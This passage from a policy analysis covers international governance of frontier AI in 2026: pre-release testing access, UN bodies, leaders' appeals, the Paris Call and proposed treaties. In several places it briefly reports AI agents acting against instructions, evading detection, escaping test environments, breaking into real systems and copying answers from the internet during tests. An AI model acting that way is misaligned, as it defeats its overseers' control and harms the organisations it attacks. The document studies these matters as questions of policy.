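On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of US organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the UK institute had not tested the model, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. De Zoete wrote to Byrne that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

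In the House of Commons on 9 September, Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about a Financial Times report on the missing model. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security, said it could also help keep the country safe, and invited other parties to join the government's discussions (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*).

Two weeks later Politico reported the apparent reason, a request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director that OpenAI and Anthropic not give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Unlike the June directive, the request was not an order, and the White House cited no law.

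A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This makes some sense, because if a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the US government would like to repair its computers before anyone else gets the model. But the UK is one of its closest intelligence partners, and a second team of testers might find dangers that the first had missed. The official also described the request as "our policy with every new frontier model". The UK's early test of GPT-6 Astra may be compatible with that policy if US officials had tested the model first.

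Even a request that only put the UK second in the queue could do harm. If a company has set aside three weeks for testing and the US government uses all three, the UK institute gets the model on the same day as the public.

The block ended within weeks. The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The Indian Express reported that he also conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume such an arrangement is permanent.

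Parliament had little to do with the outcome. A minister had lobbied in private to reverse a decision that officials of another government had also made in private. Byrne's committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about safety later that month (LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*), but by then the institute had its access back. MPs' earlier questions may have helped Narayan's case in Washington, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

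### Officials who need a company's permission

Like the working groups of the Security and Prosperity Partnership, the institute network brings officials together on technical subjects without a treaty. But while a vehicle safety official could change a crash-test rule within existing powers, most AI institutes can't begin a test until a company agrees. As seen in September, the company may want its own government's approval first.

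The excluded legislatures have caused the network no trouble so far. Nobody has tried to cut its budget or campaigned against it, probably because it makes no rules and few people know it exists. In 2026 the trouble came from a member government. The Basel Committee lasted partly because its members had the powers to carry out what they agreed and stood to lose by acting alone. Most of the institutes lack those powers, and the United States could leave the UK out for several weeks with little visible harm to itself.

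A law could partly change this. If Parliament had required companies to submit frontier models for testing before selling them in the UK, Anthropic would have had a legal reason to refuse the White House. But a British law can't cancel a US export control. A company facing both might not sell the model in Britain, and Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale there anyway. The EU would face the same problem despite its stronger powers. Legislation helps an institute most when the company wants to sell in that market and its home government doesn't object.

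### What needs to stay secret

An institute that discovers how to make a model explain how to produce a toxin can't publish the method. It also has to protect trade secrets. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies may stop sharing information if an institute passes it on too freely, unless the law compels them to share it. Confidentiality also encourages candour, because an engineer is more likely to tell a tester about an embarrassing weakness if the tester won't publicise it.

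Evaluators also need some privacy, because a developer that sees the test questions in advance can train a model to pass them, and the score then means very little. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside testing of companies' models, argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

These reasons justify keeping some things secret, but people disagree about what to do when the danger is unclear. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default. It would withhold dangerous data, methods of attack and enough of the test questions to keep the test useful, though it would share some of this with trusted governments or the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, takes the opposite default for biology tests. Its *Issue Brief* would share information with a wider audience only when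 there is high confidence that this will do no harm. If a test found that a model is bad at one step in growing a virus, the Canadian approach would probably lead to publication unless someone could explain the danger. The Forum's approach would keep the result private until someone could rule the danger out.

Thurnherr applies similar distinctions to the network itself. She proposes that the UK and US institutes should by default share testing standards, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute. They would decide case by case whether to share test results for models already released. They would normally withhold unreleased models and pre-release test results from the network, though they might share them with a trusted ally. So even a supporter of cooperation would not expect Kenya or Singapore to see a new US model before its release. Her argument depends partly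 on the institutes having no power to compel companies, and she accepts that it would weaken if they gained that power.

None of these arguments applies to much of what a legislator would want to know. Once a model is on the market, an institute could say when it received the model, how long it had for testing, which subjects it tested and whether the company refused anything. It could also publish the overall result as a range of likely scores, without revealing any of the questions. In the Canadian institute's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly would probably score between 74 and 89 per cent on similar questions.

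De Zoete already did some of this by telling MPs, in the letter to Byrne, that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra but not Mythos 5.1. If the institute published such a list for every major release, MPs would not have to learn about gaps from the Financial Times. The network could also publish its agendas, attendance lists and decisions. Some officials would probably then move awkward subjects to private calls, and some companies might hesitate to hand over a model if a refusal to answer questions would go on record.

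## Leaders' declarations and United Nations forums on frontier AI in 2026

Officials run the institute network, and most of them need a company's permission to test a new model. In 2026 presidents and prime ministers also took up frontier AI, in four largely separate processes, none of which depended on a vote in any legislature. The United Nations held a dialogue open to every member state, 22 leaders signed a public appeal, the United States and China announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and France brought governments and companies together to back a list of promises.

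### The UN's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who don't represent their governments. They summarise research on the benefits and risks of AI in a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and outside groups discuss AI, took place in Geneva in July 2026. Both bodies deal only with civilian uses.

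If an international body's legitimacy comes from the consent of governments, the UN has the strongest claim to speak for the world on AI. But its Panel and Dialogue have very little power. The Panel can't make anyone withdraw a model it finds dangerous, and the Dialogue can't adopt rules. Legislatures have no seat of their own, though a government may choose to include members of parliament in its delegation to Geneva.

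The United States is free to attend but opposes much of the project. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected global governance of AI by international bodies. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

No more than two of the Panel's 40 members may share a nationality, so Americans can hold at most two seats, although most frontier developers are American. This should reassure governments that would distrust a body run from Washington, but it also distances the Panel somewhat from the companies whose models it studies. On 21 September the Panel released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, encouraged experts from frontier companies and safety institutes to engage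 with the Panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

The General Assembly has also scheduled an informal plenary for 15 December. At informal plenaries, governments can comment and ask questions but don't adopt resolutions.

### The 118 countries outside other initiatives

The UN's best argument for a forum of its own is that most countries had no place in the others. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), its High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom Guterres had appointed, examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN. These included the AI principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), the declaration of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the committee that drafted the Council of Europe's convention. The experts found that 118 of 193 countries, most of them in the global South, had joined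 none of the seven.

Only the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had joined all seven initiatives, which is to be expected because one was a G7 statement.

The experts counted membership, so a government that had only signed a finished declaration was treated as included. The number of countries with no real say was therefore probably higher than 118. But the experts left out regional initiatives, and their count is now two years old.

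### Executives at the UN

AI for Good, a programme run by the UN's telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union, has a Global Commission with more than 40 members. The commission is separate from the Scientific Panel but about the same size. Its members include company executives but, its critics wrote, nobody from civil society or academia. The leaders of the Security and Prosperity Partnership drew much the same complaint when they set up an advisory council for companies but not for anyone else.

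The Panel weakens the complaint a little, because it gives researchers another way to advise the UN. Trade unions and consumer groups can speak at the Dialogue, but they have no standing body like the Commission. People who hear that a UN commission on AI is full of executives may also confuse it with the Panel, which has different members.

Company heads also had a prominent place at the Security Council, the only UN body that can bind every member state. The Council held a high-level meeting on AI on 23 September, during the General Assembly's annual session. The speakers named in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel.

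Bengio said some AI agents had acted against their instructions and tried to evade detection. He wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report one, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman also asked for fast and accurate incident reports, and for common standards for measuring what models can do. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems so that governments could assess frontier models themselves.

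The two executives were asking for more outside control of their own companies, so their presence is harder to dismiss as lobbying. But they also had a chance to say what that control should look like. A requirement to measure capabilities, for example, costs a large developer less than one to pay for any damage its agents cause.

### The September call

Two days before that meeting, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched an appeal in New York. The roughly one-page text refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

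The appeal calls on companies to adopt safety protocols, with tests before release and enough access for independent evaluators. It calls on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and to evaluations they can trust. It also calls on UN members to explore an international institution for frontier AI, which Støre compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

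According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Most of the others were presidents or prime ministers, but foreign ministers represented Bahrain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

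The 20 signatories are a varied group, including Germany, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore and South Africa. But only two of them, Bahrain and Kazakhstan, appear to be among the 118 countries that were party to none of the seven AI governance initiatives in the UN's count.

The biggest weakness is the absence of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India from the signatories, reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Their reasons seem to have differed. President Trump firmly opposed AI safeguards and had just promised not to let AI be destroyed, according to diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius*. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement himself when Britain chaired the G20. France was to host its own meeting seven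 weeks later.

The appeal has no legal force. It creates no agency, sets no capability thresholds and makes no testing compulsory (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). It is even looser than most non-binding arrangements because the leaders mainly ask others to act. For example, they ask companies for "mandatory" testing before release. Companies can drop requirements they set for themselves, so only a law can make testing mandatory for them, and the leaders did not promise to propose one.

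Signing such a text was easy, and no legislature had to approve it. Von der Leyen's signature is slightly less straightforward because of the 2016 court ruling on the Commission's memorandum with Switzerland. That ruling probably doesn't apply, though, because the memorandum settled terms with another government and the appeal settles nothing.

The signatories presented the appeal as a response to risks that no country can handle alone. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, wrote that effective safeguards would need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The appeal did not include a call for slower development, although Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all recently made one.

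AlgorithmWatch, a civil liberties organisation in Berlin, thought the leaders had picked the wrong problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that governments were losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

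Spielkamp is right about the time, as the Council of Europe's convention shows. Enforcing existing laws would also avoid the legitimacy problem, since elected legislatures passed them. But his remedy depends heavily on the US government, which has jurisdiction over most of the companies. If it doesn't prosecute, Kenya or Norway can do little alone, and that was a large part of the reason for the appeal.

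### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, preferred to talk to each other. Senior officials from both countries met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi Jinping then held a summit, and on 25 September the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement a day later used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead.

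The names suggest that the two governments may have different subjects in mind. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, so talks about it would be limited to the most extreme risks. Talks about AI in general could also cover US export controls on computer chips, which China is keen to discuss.

The two governments have agreed to talk and to have a way to reach each other after an incident. They don't appear to have said publicly what counts as an incident, how soon one side must warn the other, or which officials will answer. Another exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

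OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach for at least four weeks before writing to the Australian authorities. If the agent had broken into a Chinese health agency instead, the US government could not have used its channel to Beijing until OpenAI told it what had happened. A channel between governments therefore needs companies to have a duty to report such incidents, and creating that duty in the United States would normally take an act of Congress.

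Congress might at least see the terms of a channel to Beijing for AI incidents. The channel is probably significant enough that the State Department would have to report it under the Case-Zablocki Act, provided the two governments wrote down how it works and the exception for defence and intelligence doesn't apply.

Companies, civil society organisations and other governments have no seat. Their exclusion is easy to defend for a warning system. If the United States tells China that a runaway agent is attacking Chinese servers, people in other countries lose nothing and may well benefit. Their exclusion would be much harder to defend if the two governments began to decide which other countries may have the most capable models.

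A bigger doubt is whether the dialogue will last. Under President Biden, US and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but these did not grow into a regular process. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks with the United States, including meetings on safety at sea, because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. She had not meant to disrupt the talks, in which Congress had no part.

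A 1972 agreement between the US and Soviet governments did better. It set rules to stop their ships and aircraft from colliding at sea or provoking each other. The US government concluded it as an executive agreement, without a Senate vote. The agreement specified which manoeuvres captains should avoid and which signals they should use. The two navies reviewed it every year, and it outlasted the Soviet Union. Both sides risked losing ships and sailors if they ignored it. An AI channel could offer a similar shared benefit, but so far it seems to lack specific rules.

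### The Paris Call

The fourth process was a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, mostly by video. About 50 people took part, and it ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its 20 signatories were six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, according to the list from the Canadian prime minister's office in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

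The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All of them except France had signed the September call, so France was the only government the new declaration added. It also brought in companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and China did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

Some governments took part without signing. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joined the meeting, along with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. Sierra Leone appears to be one of the 118 countries. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

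No official EU representative was on the list of participants, and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* raised the question of whether France was bypassing the EU. Three of the six countries are EU members and can't set aside the AI Act by signing a declaration. Macron may just have wanted a small meeting. He also said that day that France would push for European regulation and press the Americans, the Canadians and others to do the same, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). But it was odd to leave the European Commission out of a meeting about testing models, because it has legal powers over developers that the other institutes lack.

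### What the signatories promised

The Paris Call, unlike the September call, consists largely of the signatories' own commitments. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), governments, researchers and developers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the framework is to build on the institute network's work and concentrate on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository.

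Such a repository could also reveal gaps in testing. In the case of Mythos 5.1, British MPs had to learn about these gaps from a newspaper.

The signatories also promised stronger early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and said they would study a special mechanism for cooperation. Developers are to inform the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and be able to shut them down. Governments are to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

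These promises are not binding. Libnanews notes that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration lacked effective means of enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. If a test found that a model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, the Paris Call would have the developer inform the public of the risk but let the developer judge whether the risk was too high to release the model. In *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, BetaKit also doubts how effective the promises can be without the United States and China.

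The companies' role is unusual even compared with the earlier cases. The North American Competitiveness Council could only advise ministers, but in Paris companies signed the same text as governments and made up half the signatories. There is a decent argument for having them sign. Most institutes can't test a model unless its developer agrees, so the declaration depends on the companies' cooperation. It is also easier to hold OpenAI to a promise it made itself than to one Norway made about it.

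The civil society organisations had the same formal status as the companies. One of them, LawZero, is Bengio's AI safety organisation, and SaferAI and AI Safety Connect also work on the risks of advanced AI. Ifri is a French institute for international relations. These organisations are useful for discussing whether a model can be controlled. The list included no unions, patient groups or consumer organisations, which might have asked who pays when an agent breaks into a health service.

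Some of the governments' promises go beyond what ministers can normally do alone. A government can quickly open a secure mailbox for whistleblowers, but an engineer who uses it needs a law that stops her employer from dismissing her. Liability is harder still, because if a Canadian company's model disabled hospitals in Norway, somebody would have to decide which country's courts should hear the case and whether the company or the model's user should pay. Ministers can draft answers, but legislatures usually have to pass them. Like Putnam's negotiator, the Paris signatories had therefore made promises that other people at home might refuse to carry out.

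Macron's last term ends in May 2027, so he will not see much of this through. Guterres, who backed the September call, leaves office at the end of 2026. The Security and Prosperity Partnership also relied on the attention of a few leaders, and it ended after a change of president in Washington.

The table compares the four processes.

| | UN Panel and Dialogue | September call | US-China dialogue | Paris Call |
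|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Dialogue open to 193 states; 40 experts on the Panel | Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Two governments | Six governments, ten companies, four civil society organisations |
| Main absentees | No state excluded, but the US opposed the Panel's appointment | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | All other governments | China, Google, Meta and the EU institutions; the US, UK and Japan attended without signing |
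| Legal form | Created by a General Assembly resolution | Public appeal | Separate announcements by each side | Non-binding declaration |
| Powers | Reports and discussion | None | Exchange of information, with details undefined | None; relies on promises |
| Legislatures | No seat of their own | No role | No role; Congress may have a right to see any written terms | No role, though some promises probably need new laws |
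| Outside groups | Can speak at the Dialogue | Did not sign | No role | Signed alongside governments |

The smaller groups gained little power by excluding others. The Paris Call involved only six governments, but it is non-binding, as is what the 193 governments agreed. The US-China dialogue is the smallest group and could do the most, because those two governments have authority over most frontier developers. Excluding others adds little to that potential.

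### How legislators responded

In the United States, 29 House Democrats signed a letter. Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, also wrote letters. Congress held a hearing on the day of the Security Council meeting. In November the European Parliament adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133. Committees in Australia and Britain questioned OpenAI and Anthropic directly in October.

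The 29 House members made up less than 7 per cent of the chamber and belonged to the minority party, so they could ask the administration for answers but not force it to give any. In 2007, by comparison, 362 members voted to stop officials from joining the Partnership's working groups. The European Parliament's resolution had wider support, passing by a clear majority, but it was only a request. When Parliament asked in 2013 for the suspension of the bank data agreement, the Commission declined.

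A legislator can ask governments for an agreement on AI or ask to help make one. The two requests are easy to confuse because both involve criticism of what governments are doing. Many of the legislators who spoke up in 2026 wanted governments to coordinate more. Duncan Hunter and Marcy Kaptur wanted nearly the opposite, and their amendment would have kept officials away from the meetings. People who think governments meet too little have less reason to object that the meetings are closed.

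Outside organisations mostly complained about a lack of firm action. AlgorithmWatch wanted prosecutions and fines, and CeSIA wanted stronger commitments. In Aguirre (2026), *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the leaders' calls for coordination at the UN but said the situation required practical solutions. The clearest exception was the critics of the AI for Good Global Commission, who objected to its membership.

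So exclusion does not seem to have reduced support for these four processes much yet, perhaps mainly because they have decided so little. No company has had to delay a model because of them, and no voter has lost access to anything. A legislator can safely favour cooperation before its terms are set. The European Parliament, for example, welcomed ACTA in 2010 and then rejected it in 2012.

A binding agreement on frontier AI would also give legislatures much more power than they have now, because it would normally need the European Parliament's consent and might need a vote in Congress. A government that had kept its legislature out of four rounds of declarations would then be asking it to approve the agreement.

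The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of more than 180 national parliaments, offers one way to involve legislators earlier. In October 2024 it adopted a resolution on the effects of AI on democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and urged parliaments to pass laws on AI. It is an observer at the General Assembly, so it can present a parliamentary view to the UN without a government's invitation.

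But the Union can't vote in the Assembly or block an agreement. The US Congress isn't a member, so negotiators would learn little from a Union resolution about what the Senate would accept. China's National People's Congress is a member, but it doesn't act independently of the Communist Party. The Union is probably more useful to parliaments in smaller countries, which have few staff who understand AI and can learn from what others have tried.

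### Britain's plan for the G20

Libnanews reports that Burnham intends to make AI a top priority of the British G20 presidency in 2027 and has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise. The G20 would bring in the six governments missing from the September call, including the United States and China. But only five of the 20 countries that first signed the call are G20 members in their own right (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey). Finland and Norway, which started the call, would be outside the G20.

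The G20 has no treaty and no parliament, and its leaders usually issue communiqués that create no legal duties. Burnham could therefore sign a global agreement on AI without a vote in the House of Commons, but if the agreement included compulsory testing, he would need Parliament to pass a law. In 2010, MEPs gained the most from the bank data talks by listing their conditions before the final negotiations began. British MPs could do the same in early 2027, before the governments settle a text.

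## The proposed international institution for frontier AI

The leaders who signed the September call wanted UN members to explore an international institution for frontier AI, but did not say who would vote in it or what it could order. Researchers have proposed several answers. The weakest proposed institution would keep a registry of incidents, and the strongest would let two governments forbid large training runs almost anywhere.

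### An agency like the nuclear inspectorate

Norway's prime minister compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has promoted and inspected civilian nuclear technology since 1957. Every IAEA member has one vote at the yearly General Conference, but a board of 35 governments makes most of the important decisions. Inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material to build them. If a country cheats, the board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

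*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains how governments could build an agency for AI similar to the IAEA in stages. The agency would spread the benefits of AI and check for dangerous uses. The institute network would run the first tests, governments would agree on safeguards at summits, and inspectors would eventually visit data centres. Only countries that kept to the safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips. This would be a strong incentive, because many steps in the supply chain are each handled by only one to three companies in the world.

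Legislatures would have real power at the start. They would have to regulate companies at home before an agency had anything to check, and many would also vote on the treaty. But if the agency's board consisted only of governments, as the IAEA's does, legislatures would have no seat on it, and neither would unions, companies or researchers.

The nuclear model may also fit AI badly. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only what countries without nuclear weapons declare. An AI agency would mainly have to inspect the United States and China, and each has a veto in the Security Council. If inspectors found a dangerous model in California, the US government could veto sanctions.

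### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues instead propose an International AI Organization that certifies countries. It would set minimum standards, such as requiring a licence to train a large model. It would then check whether each country had passed and enforced suitable laws. National regulators would deal with the companies. If a country failed the check, certified countries would refuse to import its AI or any product that relied on it, such as a medical scanner running on a model trained there. They might also stop selling it advanced chips.

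The organisation's power would come from import bans, which legislatures would have to pass. It could not give orders to companies. In a stricter version of the plan, a country could keep its certificate only if its own laws included the ban. Governments often fail to punish violators because each waits for another to act. Under this rule, the ban would already be law, so a government would have to change its laws to avoid punishing a violator.

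Legislatures might not feel very free to reject the required law, though, because their countries' companies would then lose export markets. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for the plan, works much like this. It has about 40 members but judges the money-laundering laws of some 200 countries and territories, and parliaments in countries without a vote have changed their laws to get off its list of weak performers.

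This design gives outsiders more representation than the others do. The board would include technical experts, civil society, and governments with and without frontier developers. But Trager and colleagues leave open whether the organisation should belong to the UN, be an independent non-profit, or be a partnership between governments and private groups. A non-profit would not need a treaty, so governments could set one up without any legislature voting on its creation.

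### A treaty run by two governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US organisation that wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Trager and colleagues also suggested a threshold of 10²⁴, but developers would need a licence to go above it rather than being banned from doing so.

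Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one. The upper limit is low, since between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the system day to day. Other countries could request inspections and might join some debates, but they would have no vote unless the United States and China admitted them to the Council.

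This design grants by far the strongest powers of any of these. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each medium-sized run in writing, and the technical body could pause one that looked dangerous. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Council would have to agree to each such inspection by consensus, so either government could block one on its own territory. The design relies on the two countries' intelligence agencies to find what inspectors can't.

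Legislatures would have to turn the treaty into domestic law, as Congress did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they would have no part in the Council's decisions. As a model for handling secrets, Scher and colleagues point to a rule among intelligence agencies that nobody may pass on information without permission from the agency that supplied it. They note that this rule can shut out even oversight bodies. Individuals outside government appear in the proposal mainly as whistleblowers, who would get protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum.

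Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that it would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They still favor it because they think the alternative may be human extinction.

### The scientists' incident body

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories included AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that the letter had 499 signatures by 19 October.

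The scientists wanted developers to keep these models off the internet by default. An international body would set standards for safely giving the models more access. Developers would have to report any containment failure to the body, which would eventually publish the reports. The recommendations quoted in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* propose creating the body "in consultation with governments" and experts in AI and cybersecurity. They don't specify members, a voting rule or penalties, and they leave out legislatures, which would still have to make the reports compulsory.

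Two years earlier, scientists had asked for a stronger body that would ensure states adopted safety measures including model registration, disclosure and tripwires (preset warning signs that trigger action), according to Fortune (2024). The narrower request may be easier for governments to accept because no company would have to withdraw a product.

Outsiders would still learn a good deal from the registry. InfoCom reports that Anthropic found three breaches of real companies in more than 141,000 test runs, and that two of the victims learned of the breach from Anthropic. Chinese developers would have to report as well, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also bypassed a test environment's restrictions and copied answers from the internet.

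Some thought a new body was unnecessary. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who did not sign, blamed the incidents mostly on engineering failures. The signatories partly agreed with LeCun, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. However, common standards are also a reasonable response to careless engineering.

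### A halt, step by step

Suppose 40 countries, including the United States and China, ratify a treaty that creates an agency with inspectors. A board of 12 governments decides by a two-thirds majority. The board forbids anyone to release or continue training a model that succeeds on its own in at least five of 20 staged attacks on a copy of a power company's network.

A company in California tests its new model and reports three successes. The agency's inspectors give the model more time and count seven. They report this to the board, which votes nine to three for a halt.

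| Step | Who decides | Who is excluded | What only a legislature can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The board, on its staff's advice | The 28 members without a board seat, all non-members, and power companies and their customers | A law that makes the threshold binding on companies |
| Detecting that a model has crossed it | The company, which runs the first tests | Everyone outside the company | A duty to report results, penalties for hiding them, and legal protection for whistleblowers |
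| Inspecting and reporting | The agency's director picks the inspectors, and the US government lets them in | Legislators and the public, who can't see the test questions | A right of entry, rules on secrets, and money for inspectors |
| Ordering the halt | The board votes, and the US government carries out the order | The model's users, including those abroad | Power to stop a private company, and money for any compensation |

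The threshold is a technical matter that also determines who bears the consequences of mistakes. If each attack has the same chance of success, a model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time, which is below the 25 per cent limit, would still succeed in five or more of 20 attacks in about 37 per cent of test rounds. The agency would then halt an acceptable model. Under the same assumption, a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time is over the limit but would pass in about 24 per cent of rounds.

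With 200 attacks and a limit of 50, both error rates would fall to roughly 5 per cent, but testing would take much longer. The company would probably prefer fewer false alarms, while the power company's customers would probably prefer fewer misses. Specialists can calculate the error rates, but they have no special right to decide which trade-off to accept.

Few countries have laws that could readily incorporate an international threshold. Of the jurisdictions compared in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, only the EU and South Korea combine a definition of general-purpose AI with a numerical threshold. The United States, which the comparison doesn't cover, has no federal law specifically for these models, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*.

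In the example, the Senate has approved the treaty, but the House of Representatives would also have to pass the necessary law and budget. After the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress took 18 months to do this. The resulting law requires a warrant when an owner refuses to let inspectors in. It also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

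Without such a law, the US government could perhaps use export controls to cut off the model's foreign users, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Its power to stop the company from training or selling the model at home is much less clear. If it lacked that power, the board's halt would be largely unenforceable.

The four designs would handle the same model differently. An agency that copied the IAEA could report the United States to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Under certification, the US regulator would have to act, and if it refused, the whole country could lose its certificate. That threat is so severe that other countries might not dare to carry it out. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could pause the training run at once unless the United States or China vetoed the pause. The scientists' body could set a containment standard and record a breach,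 but its proposed tasks don't include stopping the model.

### How frontier AI changes the cost of exclusion

Exclusion is more damaging when the tests are secret. In the example, outsiders could not tell whether the halt had prevented a blackout or kept a harmless product off the market. The Basel Committee at least published its formula, so outsiders could dispute it.

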